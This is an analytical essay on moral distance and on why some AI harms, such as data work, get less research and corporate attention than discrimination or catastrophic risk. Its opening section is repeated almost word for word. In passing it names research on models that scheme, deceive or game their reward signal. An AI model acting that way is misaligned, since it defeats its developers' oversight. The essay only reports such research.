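# Moral distance and which AI harms receive attention

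## What moral distance means and which AI harms are compared

Moral distance is a separation between people who act and the people their actions affect, where the separation weakens the actors' moral concern. The best-known account of the idea is the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989). He argued that bureaucracy and technology let people take part in cruelty they would have found hard to commit face to face. Later writers used the idea to explain fraud at firms such as Enron, and then to ask whether drones make killing easier.

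Moral distance applies to AI in two ways. Companies and public bodies use AI systems to make decisions about people whom nobody in the organisation ever meets. The researchers, journalists and campaigners who work on AI harms are also closer to some victims than to others, which may help to explain why some harms have large literatures and organised campaigns while others have almost nothing.

### Proximity distance and bureaucratic distance

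Villegas-Galaviz and Martin (2023), in *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, distinguished two kinds of moral distance that AI creates. Proximity distance is separation in space, time or culture. Bureaucratic distance comes from hierarchy, complex processes and what they call principlism, a reliance on abstract principles so strict that the particular person is overlooked.

Their example of distance in space is Amazon, which rated its delivery drivers by algorithm and fired some of them by automated email. A human manager might once have driven the same routes, would know what a bad score meant on a given day, and would have to deal with the driver before dismissing him. Their example of cultural distance is an imagined university that screens applicants from many countries with one algorithm. Only one in twenty Spanish students gets the highest grade, so a simple conversion into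 a more generous system marks Spanish applicants down. This can happen without any ill will if the designers don't know how Spanish schools grade.

Distance in time leads people to discount consequences, which become easier to ignore the further off they are. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin illustrate this with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up offensive language from Twitter users in 2016. The example is weak because the trouble began within hours. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin also cite Stephen Gardiner and Hans Jonas, whose writing on obligations to future generations fits the concept better.

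Under bureaucratic distance, hierarchy lets people hand responsibility up to whoever gave the order. In AI, this covers developers who build what their managers demand and staff who defer to a system's output as if it came from a superior. Complex processes produce what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. When many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it is hard to say who is accountable for it, and each contributor feels less responsible. AI makes this worse when the people running a system cannot trace how it reached a result. An example of principlism would be a university that judges every applicant on the same variables in the name of equality, and so turns away a student whose grades fell while she cared for a sick parent.

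AI engineering is a clear case of many hands. In a 2023 study cited in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), Widder and Nafus found that modular software encourages engineers to pass ethical responsibility to people upstream or downstream in the supply chain, or to another team. The engineers recognise the harm in principle, and nobody deals with it. Bureaucratic distance can also arise among people who are trying to help. One interviewee in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), a study that touches on technology for detecting trafficking and forced labour, described "a lot of layers in between" the charities that understand exploitation and the developers who write the code.

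Villegas-Galaviz and Martin make a conceptual argument with illustrations and do not measure how much concern fades with distance. They grant that distance has merits, since a decision-maker who never meets the applicants has fewer chances to favour friends. They distinguish moral distance, in which a person never sees the whole situation, from moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that ethical rules do not apply to them. Their remedy is the ethics of care, a moral theory that starts from relationships and particular needs.

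Their subject is the firm that makes a harmful decision. A researcher choosing a topic or a donor choosing a cause has usually harmed no one. Applying moral distance to them assumes that whatever weakens the conscience of people who cause harm also weakens the interest of people who could help. That seems psychologically plausible to me, but it needs its own evidence.

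## What moral distance means and which AI harms are compared

Moral distance is a separation between actors and the people they affect that weakens the actors' moral concern. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman gave the idea its best-known statement in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), arguing that bureaucracy and technology let people take part in cruelty they would have found hard to commit face to face. Later writers used the idea to explain fraud at firms such as Enron, and then to ask whether drones make killing easier.

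Moral distance applies to AI in two ways. Companies and public bodies use AI systems to make decisions about people whom nobody in the organisation ever meets. The researchers, journalists and campaigners who work on AI harms are also closer to some victims than to others, which may help explain why some harms have large literatures and organised campaigns while others have almost nothing.

### Proximity distance and bureaucratic distance

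Villegas-Galaviz and Martin (2023), in *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, describe two kinds of moral distance that AI creates. Proximity distance is separation in space, time or culture. Bureaucratic distance comes from hierarchy, complex processes and what they call principlism, which means relying so strictly on abstract principles that the particular person is overlooked.

Their example of distance in space is Amazon, which rated its delivery drivers by algorithm and fired some of them by automated email. A human manager might once have driven the same routes, would know what a bad score meant on a given day, and would have to deal with the driver before firing him. For distance in culture, they imagine a university that screens applicants from many countries with one algorithm. Only one in twenty Spanish students gets the highest grade, so a simple conversion into a more generous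 system marks Spanish applicants down. This can happen without any ill will if the designers don't know how Spanish schools grade.

Distance in time works through discounting, meaning that people more easily ignore consequences that are further off. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin illustrate this with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up offensive language from Twitter users in 2016. The example is weak because the trouble began within hours. They also cite Stephen Gardiner and Hans Jonas, whose writing on obligations to future generations fits the concept better.

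Under bureaucratic distance, hierarchy lets people pass responsibility up to whoever gave the order. In AI this covers developers who build what their managers demand and staff who defer to a system's output as if it came from a superior. Complex processes produce what Dennis Thompson, writing about government in 1980, called the problem of many hands. When many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it is hard to say who is accountable for it, and each feels less responsible. AI makes this worse when even the people running a system cannot trace how it reached a result. A university would show principlism if it judged every applicant on the same variables in the name of equality, and so rejected a student whose grades fell while she cared for a sick parent.

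AI engineering is a clear case of many hands. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Widder and Nafus, which found that modular software encourages engineers to pass ethical responsibility to people upstream or downstream in the supply chain, or to other teams. The engineers recognise the harm in principle, but nobody deals with it. Bureaucratic distance can also arise among people who are trying to help. One interviewee in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), a study that touches on technology for detecting forced labour, described "a lot of layers in between" the charities that understand exploitation and the developers who write the code.

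Villegas-Galaviz and Martin make a conceptual argument with illustrations and do not measure how fast concern fades with distance. They grant that distance has merits, since a decision-maker who never meets the applicants has fewer chances to favour friends. They distinguish moral distance, in which a person never sees the whole situation, from moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that ethical rules do not apply to them. They propose the ethics of care as a remedy, a moral theory that starts from relationships and particular needs.

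Their subject is firms that make harmful decisions. A researcher choosing a topic or a donor choosing a cause usually hasn't harmed the victims. Applying moral distance to researchers and donors assumes that whatever weakens the conscience of people who cause harm also weakens the interest of people who could help. This assumption is plausible but needs separate evidence.

### Severity, attention, salience and obligation

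Arguments about neglected harms often slide between four different things.

The severity of a harm depends on how many people it affects, how much each of them loses, whether the harm can be undone and, if it has not happened yet, how likely it is. Attention is the share of research, reporting, campaigning or policy effort that the harm receives. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) treat attention, like funding, as a scarce resource that groups with different worries about AI compete for.

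Salience is how strongly something draws notice, regardless of its importance. A photograph of one wronged man is more salient than a small skew in a lender's approval rates, though the skew may cost far more people far more money. Salience is only one cause of attention. A grant or a career can also keep a researcher for years on a subject that nobody else finds striking.

Obligation is what a person or organization owes the victims, and it depends on who that person or organization is. A company that wrongs ten people owes them redress even if the harm is small by world standards and no journalist reports it.

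*Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026, with Serena Oduro as co-author) quotes Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, replying to a question about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He said that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Few would dispute this as a claim about severity, but it is easy to slide from there to a conclusion about how much attention extinction should get. That also depends on how likely extinction is, what extra effort would achieve and how much effort already goes into preventing it. Tegmark's remark also has no bearing on what a police force owes a person whom its cameras misidentify.

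People also make the reverse mistake: when a field does not discuss a harm, they infer that its members do not care about the victims. The field may leave the subject out because a neighbouring field already covers it. Silva replies that this division of labour breaks down in practice. Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that set thresholds at which the company must act, but most have no threshold for discriminatory harm. Silva names the NVIDIA and Cohere frameworks as exceptions.

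### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics is the research community centred on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions. It draws on applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), it gained momentum when deployed systems began to produce visible, documented harms. Researchers met early on at a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The workshop's organisers listed their concerns as automated decisions in commerce, employment, healthcare, education and policing (NeurIPS, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*). The workshop series grew into its own conference, now called FAccT, which first met in New York in February 2018, with more than 450 people expected (ACM FAccT, 2018). A second conference,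 AIES, began the same year. Typical papers deal with biased predictions, facial recognition, or people who have no way to contest an automated decision.

AI safety is the research community centred on catastrophic risk and on capable AI systems that are misaligned, misused or uncontrolled. A misaligned system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2003 proposed a thought experiment about a powerful machine whose only aim is to make paperclips. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into a technical agenda. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025) in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, its five problems include systems that game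 their reward signal and the difficulty of supervising a system on tasks too large for a human to check. Much of the field's moral outlook and money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where effort does the most good.

The two communities also publish differently. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety, so they collected many of its papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Much safety work appears as preprints or as posts on LessWrong and the more selective Alignment Forum. In *An Alignment Journal*, the founders of a planned journal describe this system as very fast but uneven, with deep expert review only for the most popular work. A comparison of the two communities that counts only conference papers will therefore miss some AI safety work.

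The boundary between the two communities is disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI should count as AI safety, including work on bias and privacy. They concede that many safety researchers reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. The definition matters, they argue, because a field's borders influence whom governments treat as experts and which work gets priority. Writers who contrast the two communities still usually use the narrower meaning.

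Safety researchers also study the misuse of systems already on sale, so the contrast between them and ethics researchers is not simply one of future against present harms. Both groups worry about opaque models and weak human oversight. According to Roytburg and Miller, they differ in how they explain failures. Safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to trace it to the unequal society in which people built and used the system.

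### Three harms seen from California or London

Moral distance has to be measured from someone, and a researcher in California or London is a fair stand-in for the people whose choices decide which AI harms get studied. Transformer reports that AI safety clusters in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics experts, of whom 47.3% were in North America and 44.1% in Europe, though most of them came through a single conference, so these shares may not hold for the whole field.

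**Data work** is the human labour of labelling, checking and moderating the material that goes into AI systems. Companies buy much of it through contractors in poorer countries, and the workers are often paid little. These workers are far from the Californian researcher in space and culture, and at least one other firm stands between them. But the harm is happening now, in the making of a product the researcher may use every day.

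**Discrimination by systems used in the researcher's own country** includes a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care, and face analysis software with much higher error rates for some groups than for others. Police have also arrested innocent people after false face matches. These harms are close in space and time, but whether they are close socially depends on who the researcher is. The organisational chain can also be long, as when one company writes the software, a hospital buys it, and a clinician acts on the score.

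**Catastrophic risk** is the possibility of harm on a very large scale. Silva finds that company frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and loss of human control over AI. No disaster of the feared size has occurred. Estimates of when one might occur vary, and Transformer reports that many people in the field expect superintelligent AI to disrupt or destroy humanity within a decade, if not sooner. The harm would be as close as possible to researchers in space and social group, because they would be among the victims.

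| Dimension | Data work | Discrimination at home | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Far | Near | Near |
| Time | Near | Near | A few years or many, depending on the forecaster |
| Culture and social group | Far | Varies with the researcher | Near |
| Organisation | Far: contractors in between | Fairly far: developer, buyer and user are separate | Near for staff of an AI company, farther for others |

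These placements are rough, and they depend on the observer as much as on the harm. For someone in Nairobi, data work is local and a biased hospital algorithm in Chicago is remote. The rows also cannot be added up, because they have no common unit. The mixture is still useful because the dimensions lead to different predictions. If distance in time determined attention, catastrophic risk should receive the least of the three, whereas data work should receive the least if distance in space and social group determined it.

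The table has no row for probability, which matters a great deal for catastrophic risk, because Villegas-Galaviz and Martin's scheme does not include it. How likely a harm is and how soon it would happen are separate questions, so a person who gives little thought to a future catastrophe may be discounting it because it is far off or because it seems unlikely.

### From a harm to a response

A harm usually goes through several steps before it leads to a new law or research programme. Someone suffers it, and someone else, perhaps a relative or a reporter, is concerned enough to do something. The case is recorded in a news story, a court file, or an incident database, which is a public collection of reported cases in which an AI system was involved in harm. Advocates take it up, researchers then study it, and governments may act.

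Distance can interfere at each step, and small disadvantages compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that after a harm occurs a nearby case has an 80% chance of getting through each of the four remaining steps (concern, record, advocacy, response) and a distant one has a 60% chance. If the steps are independent, about 41% of nearby cases and 13% of distant ones get a response, a threefold gap that can arise without anyone deciding to ignore distant victims.

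Real cases do not always follow this order. A researcher's audit may document a harm before the victims know about it, which can easily happen when an algorithm quietly turns people down. Concern about catastrophic risk did not start with victims or a case file, since neither exists yet. Researchers and governments learned of the risk through arguments, forecasts and tests on models.

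## How research attention is divided among AI harms

Published research is the easiest kind of attention to measure because conference papers are public and dated. But someone has to decide what each paper is about, and those decisions strongly affect which harms appear to get studied.

### Counting papers at ten conferences

The most detailed count comes from Silva and Oduro, who collected the 69,290 main-track papers with usable abstracts that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, three cover language processing, and three (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO) cover ethics and society. The ethics and society conferences accepted only 2.5% of the papers.

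A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI ethics, AI safety, reliability and explanation of narrower systems, or general machine learning. It was instructed to keep doubtful papers at this stage, and it classed 8,374 as ethics or safety. A related model with a much longer prompt then judged how central ethics or safety was to each of these. Removing the papers that treated it as a side note left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. For each of them, the second model recorded the subject, the methods, any mention of harm to people and any treatment of race.

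Silva and Oduro checked these labels by running the same prompts through another developer's model on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper and 85% of the time on whether ethics or safety was central to it. Most papers passed the second test, so much of that agreement could be chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and runs from 0 (chance level) to 1 (perfect agreement), was only 0.46 for that test, compared with 0.70 for mentions of harm to people and 0.91 for naming Black communities. The totals for safety and ethics are therefore less reliable than the figures on race. One of the two researchers then settled 131 disagreements by hand and sided with the study's own model in 73% of them. That researcher had helped write the definitions, so was not an independent judge, and reviewing only disagreements cannot catch mistakes that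 both models made.

The ten conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The share rose most between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total throughout. Safety papers narrowly outnumbered them in 2025, but over the six years combined there were nearly twice as many ethics papers. These counts don't measure whether safety drew people or money away from other work.

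The table lists the largest subjects that Silva and Oduro found in each class, and some small ones that matter for the three recurring examples.

| Subject | Class | Papers | Share of class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | Ethics | 1,778 | 42.1% |
| Privacy and surveillance | Ethics | 976 | 23.1% |
| Labour and data work | Ethics | 58 | 1.4% |
| Global South and decolonial perspectives | Ethics | 42 | 1.0% |
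| Environmental and societal impact | Ethics | 33 | 0.8% |
| Interpretability | Safety | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | Safety | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | Safety | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risk | Safety | 28 | 1.3% |

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, and alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. The last row combines 14 papers on models that deceive or scheme, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on ways to limit the damage an untrustworthy model could do, and one on biological weapons. These subjects are closest to the disasters people usually have in mind when they argue for AI safety, and they account for about one safety paper in eighty.

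Only 246 safety abstracts (11.3%) mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts. The coding rule exaggerates this gap somewhat, because a mention of catastrophic risk alone did not count as harm to people. For example, an abstract whose only stated motive was preventing a mass-casualty attack would not have counted.

### Does the line between catastrophe and bias follow the victim?

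Silva and Oduro wanted to test an idea from Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican writer and philosopher. In a 2003 essay, Wynter argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, who is white, bourgeois and supposedly rational, as if he were all of humanity. She called this figure Man and the substitution his "overrepresentation". Colonisers and slaveholders relied on the same picture when they cast Black and Indigenous people as less than human. Silva and Oduro suspect that people in AI safety make the same substitution when they speak of protecting humanity. If so, these people would call whatever threatens Man a catastrophe and classify harms to Black communities as bias.

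They turned this into three predictions and said in advance what would refute each. Research on racial harm would not spread through the general conferences as safety research did. Safety researchers would rely on tests of models and seldom on evidence from affected people, deployed systems or audits. And researchers would describe racial harm as bias, even when a safety measure had caused it.

Silva and Oduro report that all three predictions held. Of the 254 papers with a real focus on race, 139 appeared at the three small ethics conferences and only 30 at the four machine-learning conferences. About 94% of safety papers used automated metrics. About 1% of them drew on human participants, compared with about 10% of ethics papers. Only three of the 254 abstracts described racial harm in safety terms. No safety abstract named Black or African-diaspora communities, while 77 ethics abstracts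 did. Silva and Oduro conclude that whether a harm counts as a catastrophe or as bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is.

The counts do not fully support that conclusion, because the sorting rules produce part of the result. Work on social bias in language models went to the ethics class unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models, so few papers on race could end up in the safety class. Silva and Oduro admit this and offer three measures that they consider independent of the class labels, but some are more independent than others. The first, how often safety papers engage with race, still depends on the sorting rule, which has already removed most of the candidates. The second, the vocabulary of each abstract, was judged separately, but words such as "bias" and "fairness" count as ethics vocabulary, and it is hard to write about a racial disparity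 without them. The third, venue, is the most independent. It shows a real separation but not the reason for it, since a researcher may send work on race to FAccT simply because reviewers there know the literature.

Silva and Oduro also never measured severity. To show that severity does not matter, they would have to compare harms of similar size that fall on different victims. People worried about catastrophe cite severity as the reason for their focus. Silva and Oduro quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who told *Rolling Stone* in 2023 that machines replacing us would be "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". They reply that what counts as catastrophic depends on who is defining it, which may well be true but cannot be established by counting papers.

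The small number of papers on catastrophic risk is also a difficulty for Wynter's reading. If safety researchers mainly studied dangers to people like themselves, the corpus should contain more than 28 papers on catastrophic risk, the most feared of those dangers, yet it contains nine times as many focused on race. A defender of the reading could answer that interpretability and alignment training are meant to prevent catastrophe, and that a subject label does not record a researcher's motive. This is a reasonable answer, but it means the counts can neither confirm nor refute the reading.

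The corpus also leaves out laboratory reports, forum posts and preprints, where much of the work on dangerous capabilities appears. It excludes journals too, and so misses research on harms to Black people. Silva and Oduro's corpus contains none of their leading examples of such harm, which are the 2018 study of face analysis, the 2019 study of a health algorithm in *Science* and a 2024 study of dialect prejudice in *Nature*.

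Two of their findings survive these objections better than the rest. One group of safety papers, on harm and trustworthiness evaluations, is defined to include work on biased and unfair outputs, yet none of its 91 papers treats race as a substantial topic. Several other papers found that toxicity filters, detoxification and alignment training work badly for speakers of African American English. A filter that works badly for one group of users is a safety failure in the ordinary sense, but the researchers who found these failures framed and published them as ethics. Because they chose that framing themselves, this is weak evidence that safety researchers excluded the subject. It is better evidence that the two communities have settled into a division of subjects that neither questions much.

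### Distant people within AI ethics

The contrast is sharper within the ethics class, where the boundary between safety and ethics doesn't affect the comparison. Silva and Oduro found about 31 papers on fairness and discrimination for every one on labour and data work. The labour category also covers more than data workers, so fewer than 58 papers may be about them. Data work and the Global South are both far from a typical Western researcher in space and social group, and both receive very little attention, as proximity distance would predict.

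The fairness papers mostly concern people close to the researchers. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 416 papers from FAccT's first five years, 2018 to 2022, and could analyse the 128 that used data about people from identifiable countries. In 84% of those, every participant came from a Western country, and in 63% every participant came from the United States. In only 7% did every participant come from outside the West. At CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, the share with only Western participants was about 76%.

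Many of the "participants" were rows in old datasets, so the word is slightly misleading. Seventy per cent of the papers used only ready-made data. Twenty-three used a dataset of American incomes called Adult, 21 used COMPAS, which contains records of American criminal defendants, and 13 used a set of German credit applicants. Septiandri and colleagues counted a dataset again each time someone reused it, so Americans make up 93.6% of all participants in their figures. Much of this imbalance may come from the convenience of ready-made data. Data that researchers gathered through interviews or surveys were a little less Western, but the difference was not statistically significant.

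Those figures are now at least four years old, and newer counts measure different things. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a review of the field, tracked first authors' institutions. Those in the Global South accounted for about 5% of contributions in earlier years, and the review reports an "almost 20% uptick" in 2023, which could mean either the new share or the size of the rise. Most papers that named a country in the title or abstract still named one in the Global North. For *Voices in the Loop* (2026), researchers mapped 131 participatory AI projects, in which affected people help to shape a system. Of these, 38 were in North America, 27 in Europe, 16 in Africa, 11 in Asia, seven in Latin America and five in Oceania, while the other 27 covered several regions or the whole world. About half were in North America and Europe. This share is lower than the 84% figure, but it counts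 project locations rather than study participants, and the researchers warn that the distribution reflects how they assembled their collection.

Research attention is also uneven within the Global South. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) notes that much of the work on Global South settings, including its own, concerns India and its neighbours. It adds that scholars from poorer countries often struggle to meet the visa and travel costs of conferences that require in-person attendance.

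Distance is only one possible explanation for the gap between 1,778 and 58. The model gave each paper one primary subject, so a study of biased loan decisions in Kenya could count under fairness and not toward the Global South total. CHI is not among the ten conferences, and some research on working conditions probably appears there or in social science journals. Fairness also suits a machine-learning conference because researchers can download a dataset, define unfairness as a number and reduce it, whereas finding out how moderators in another country are paid takes interviews and trust. I am also cautious about relying on distance alone because only 33 papers are on environmental and societal impact, and some of that damage happens close to the researchers. Ease of measurement and distance probably work together, because distant harms are often harder to measure.

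### Two groups of co-authors

If safety and ethics researchers worked together regularly, a harm documented by one group would be more likely to reach the other. Roytburg and Miller examined how often they do. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 216 keywords, then used a language model to confirm which of the matching papers were safety or ethics research, leaving 6,442. Based on the keywords, they classified 2,874 of these as safety only, 2,959 as ethics only and 609 as a mixture.

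By this count the two fields are almost the same size, while Silva and Oduro found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers. Most of the difference comes from how each pair defines safety. Among the 4,317 papers that appear in both studies, Silva and Oduro's labels match 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels. Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety includes robustness, verification and uncertainty estimates for any kind of model. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* used a broad definition that counted algorithmic fairness and gender bias as safety, and found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research. *Brainrot* (2026), which mapped what companies and technical researchers prioritise in generative AI, concluded that discrimination and hate speech had been a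 primary safety concern from the start. The claim that AI safety ignores discrimination is therefore true only under the narrower definition, which excludes most discrimination research.

Roytburg and Miller built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked those who had written together. They report that 83.1% of the links joined two authors from the same field. Random mixing between two groups of similar size would give about 50%, and they used randomised versions of the network to confirm that chance does not explain the result.

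Just over half of the authors in the network (2,328) had keywords from both fields across their papers, but the calculation behind the 83.1% seems to have either left them out or assigned each of them to one field. The 83.1% matches the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) exactly if every link is counted as within safety, within ethics, or between the two. If the calculation left the mixed authors out, it omitted the people most likely to connect the two fields.

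Roytburg and Miller also report that a few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. However, the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration is a feature of any network with a few very prolific co-authors, not of these fields in particular. The share of safety-ethics pairs that could reach each other within five steps is a better measure of the separation. It was 16.9%, against 21.5% under random labels, which is a real but modest gap.

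The co-authorship network shows that people who study misaligned systems and people who study discrimination mostly work in different teams, which makes it easier for either group not to hear about the victims the other is concerned with. But specialists in most fields write with other specialists, and the study does not compare this divide with the one between, say, researchers in computer vision and in learning theory. Co-authorship also does not show who reads whom.

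### Which harms developers and outsiders evaluate

Counting papers gives each one equal weight, though some reach far more readers than others. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared generative AI papers from companies and universities between 2020 and March 2025. Companies produced 1,527 papers with 119,845 citations, while universities produced 3,578 papers with 78,858 citations. Companies wrote about 30% of the papers but received about 60% of the citations, so their choice of what to study has a disproportionate influence on what others discuss.

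Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, read 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, most by outsiders. They scored each on seven social impacts: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result, and 3 enough detail to understand how the evaluation was done.

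Developers' own reports scored an average of 0.77, and outsiders' work averaged 2.64. The method probably widens this gap. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each impact, so every study they included had evaluated at least one, while a developer's report scored zero for each impact it left out. Comparing impacts is more informative than comparing the two groups. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, received the most consistent coverage from both groups. Data and moderation labour appeared in only 8% of developers' release reports, and outsiders hardly covered it either. In the second and third quarters of 2025, the average score for labour was zero.

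Outside researchers have a practical reason for saying little about data labour. Anyone with access to a model can test it for slurs or stereotypes, but only the developer knows how many people labelled its data, in which countries and for which tasks. Independent researchers therefore can't easily make up for a company's silence on labour, as they can on bias. Bureaucratic distance adds to physical distance because the organisation that could describe the harm has little reason to do so.

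Interviews with ten people at companies and non-profit developers suggest that motives also affect which harms receive attention. One company employee said evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another interviewee said that companies concentrate on toxic output because it fits how they already manage reputational risk. Developers' reports on environmental impact declined after the third quarter of 2023 and their reports on bias became less detailed, even though companies had shown that they could produce both. An employee attributed the reduced attention to bias partly to the political climate. Ten people are too few to represent the industry, and few of those the researchers approached outside Europe and North America responded. Still, commercial incentive explains the fall in environmental reporting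 better than moral distance does, since environmental damage was no more distant in 2025 than in 2023.

### Which harms oblige a company to act

Attention has direct consequences in the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, because a harm that a framework covers can delay a model's release or stop its development.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, and nearly all cover cyberattacks. Many also cover AI that automates AI research or operates beyond human control. NVIDIA and Cohere are again the exceptions in covering discrimination. NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination at scale and requires an independent committee to approve any model with the highest risk score. Cohere includes ordinary uses that lead to illegal discrimination. None of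 the twelve companies includes the treatment of data workers or damage to the environment. The report adds that the frameworks put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent. The comparison uses 2025 versions of the frameworks, and Anthropic has since replaced its version.

At the highest level of OpenAI's framework, the company must halt development until it has met specified safeguards, and Meta's framework requires the company to stop. The frameworks are voluntary, however, and few outsiders have checked whether companies comply.

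A company may still address a harm that its framework leaves out. Discrimination law applies to companies whatever they promise about catastrophic risk, and Microsoft's framework refers models of low or medium risk back to a separate Responsible AI programme. Microsoft says it tracks capabilities that could "threaten national security or pose at-scale public safety risks", a narrower purpose than preventing harm in general. Some critics think it tracks too few capabilities even for catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft 25% for its coverage of known risks and asked it to better justify leaving out persuasion and loss of control.

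The form of these frameworks also favours some harms over others. They rely on if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model can give a novice real help in making a weapon, the company must tighten its security and restrict access. This form suits harms that depend on what a model can do. Discrimination usually appears in use and depends on who uses the system and for what, so it is harder to tie to a single test before release, though NVIDIA's entry suggests that a company can try. A capability threshold cannot cover the mistreatment of data workers, because that happens while the company is still building the model.

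## How distance to a victim affects the sense of obligation

Psychologists can test how distance itself affects the sense of obligation by writing two stories that differ only in where the victim is and asking people how strongly they ought to help. Counts of papers can show that researchers write little about distant data workers, but not whether distance is the reason, since a content moderator in Nairobi differs from a loan applicant in Chicago in many other ways. The psychological results have changed considerably in the past decade, and some of the best-known findings came from small experiments and were not reproduced in much larger ones.

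### What usually comes with distance

A person close to a victim usually differs from a distant one in several ways at once. She sees the suffering herself instead of reading about it, and she can probably do more to help, and sooner. She is also more likely to share a nationality or language with the victim, and the need is more salient to her. If people feel a stronger duty to those nearby, any of these differences could explain it.

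Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann tried to separate these factors in the five experiments of *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation* (2013). Their most useful test borrowed two cases from the philosopher Frances Kamm, who argues that nearness can strengthen a duty to help. In one, you are visiting a foreign country and walk past a pond where you see many children drowning. You can save one of them by putting $500 into a machine that triggers rescue equipment. In the other, you know that children are drowning in a distant part of that country, and putting $500 into the same kind of machine will save one. The children are foreign to you in both cases, but the cases differ in more than distance, because you see the children in the near case and only know about them in the far one.

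In experiments, people seemed to feel slightly more obliged to help when the victim was near. *Singer vs Kamm on Distance*, a set of lecture notes on these experiments, quotes Nagel and Waldmann's explanation that the difference comes from "informational directness", meaning how directly the victim's suffering reaches the person who could help. When near and far victims' suffering reached that person equally directly, distance had no effect on the ratings, even though the experiments had considerable statistical power. Kamm and Peter Singer disagree about whether distance matters morally, but both had assumed that it at least influences people's judgments.

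A person's means of helping can also be in a different place from the person, as when a donor in Berlin has a boat moored in Manila. *Spatial distance, availability of means, and moral obligation judgments* (Nagel and Waldmann, 2013) reports that people felt a stronger obligation when the means were close to the victim. The study tested both people who judged one case alone and people who compared cases, since a difference nobody notices in a single story can become obvious when two are side by side. In a 2016 paper, Nagel and Waldmann pooled 20 further experiments and concluded that people partly infer that nearby means will work better. For AI, this suggests that the felt duty depends on who has the power to help. A manager in San Francisco who sets the terms of a labelling contract is far from the labellers but has a means of helping close to them.

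The effect of shared group membership on helping has held up better than the effect of physical distance. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, repeated a 2011 study of charitable giving with 1,403 participants and found that people preferred to help their own group (d = 0.52). Cohen's d is the gap between two averages in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If Western researchers do care less about Kenyan moderators, nationality is a better-supported reason than physical distance.

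Contributing to a harm can also strengthen the duty. Flade, Messer and Imhoff, in *Confronting Consumers' Complicity*, studied consumers' duty to sweatshop workers, who resemble data workers in being poorly paid, far away and part of a product's supply chain. They reanalysed five exploratory studies with 1,460 participants and ran two preregistered studies with 778 and 528. Participants judging other people thought that a buyer of sweatshop goods had a moderately stronger duty to support the workers than an uninvolved bystander did. By the same reasoning, a researcher who uses a chatbot every day owes the people who labelled its training data more than she owes other strangers. But judging someone else's duty requires no sacrifice, so these ratings are a poor guide to what she would feel about her own.

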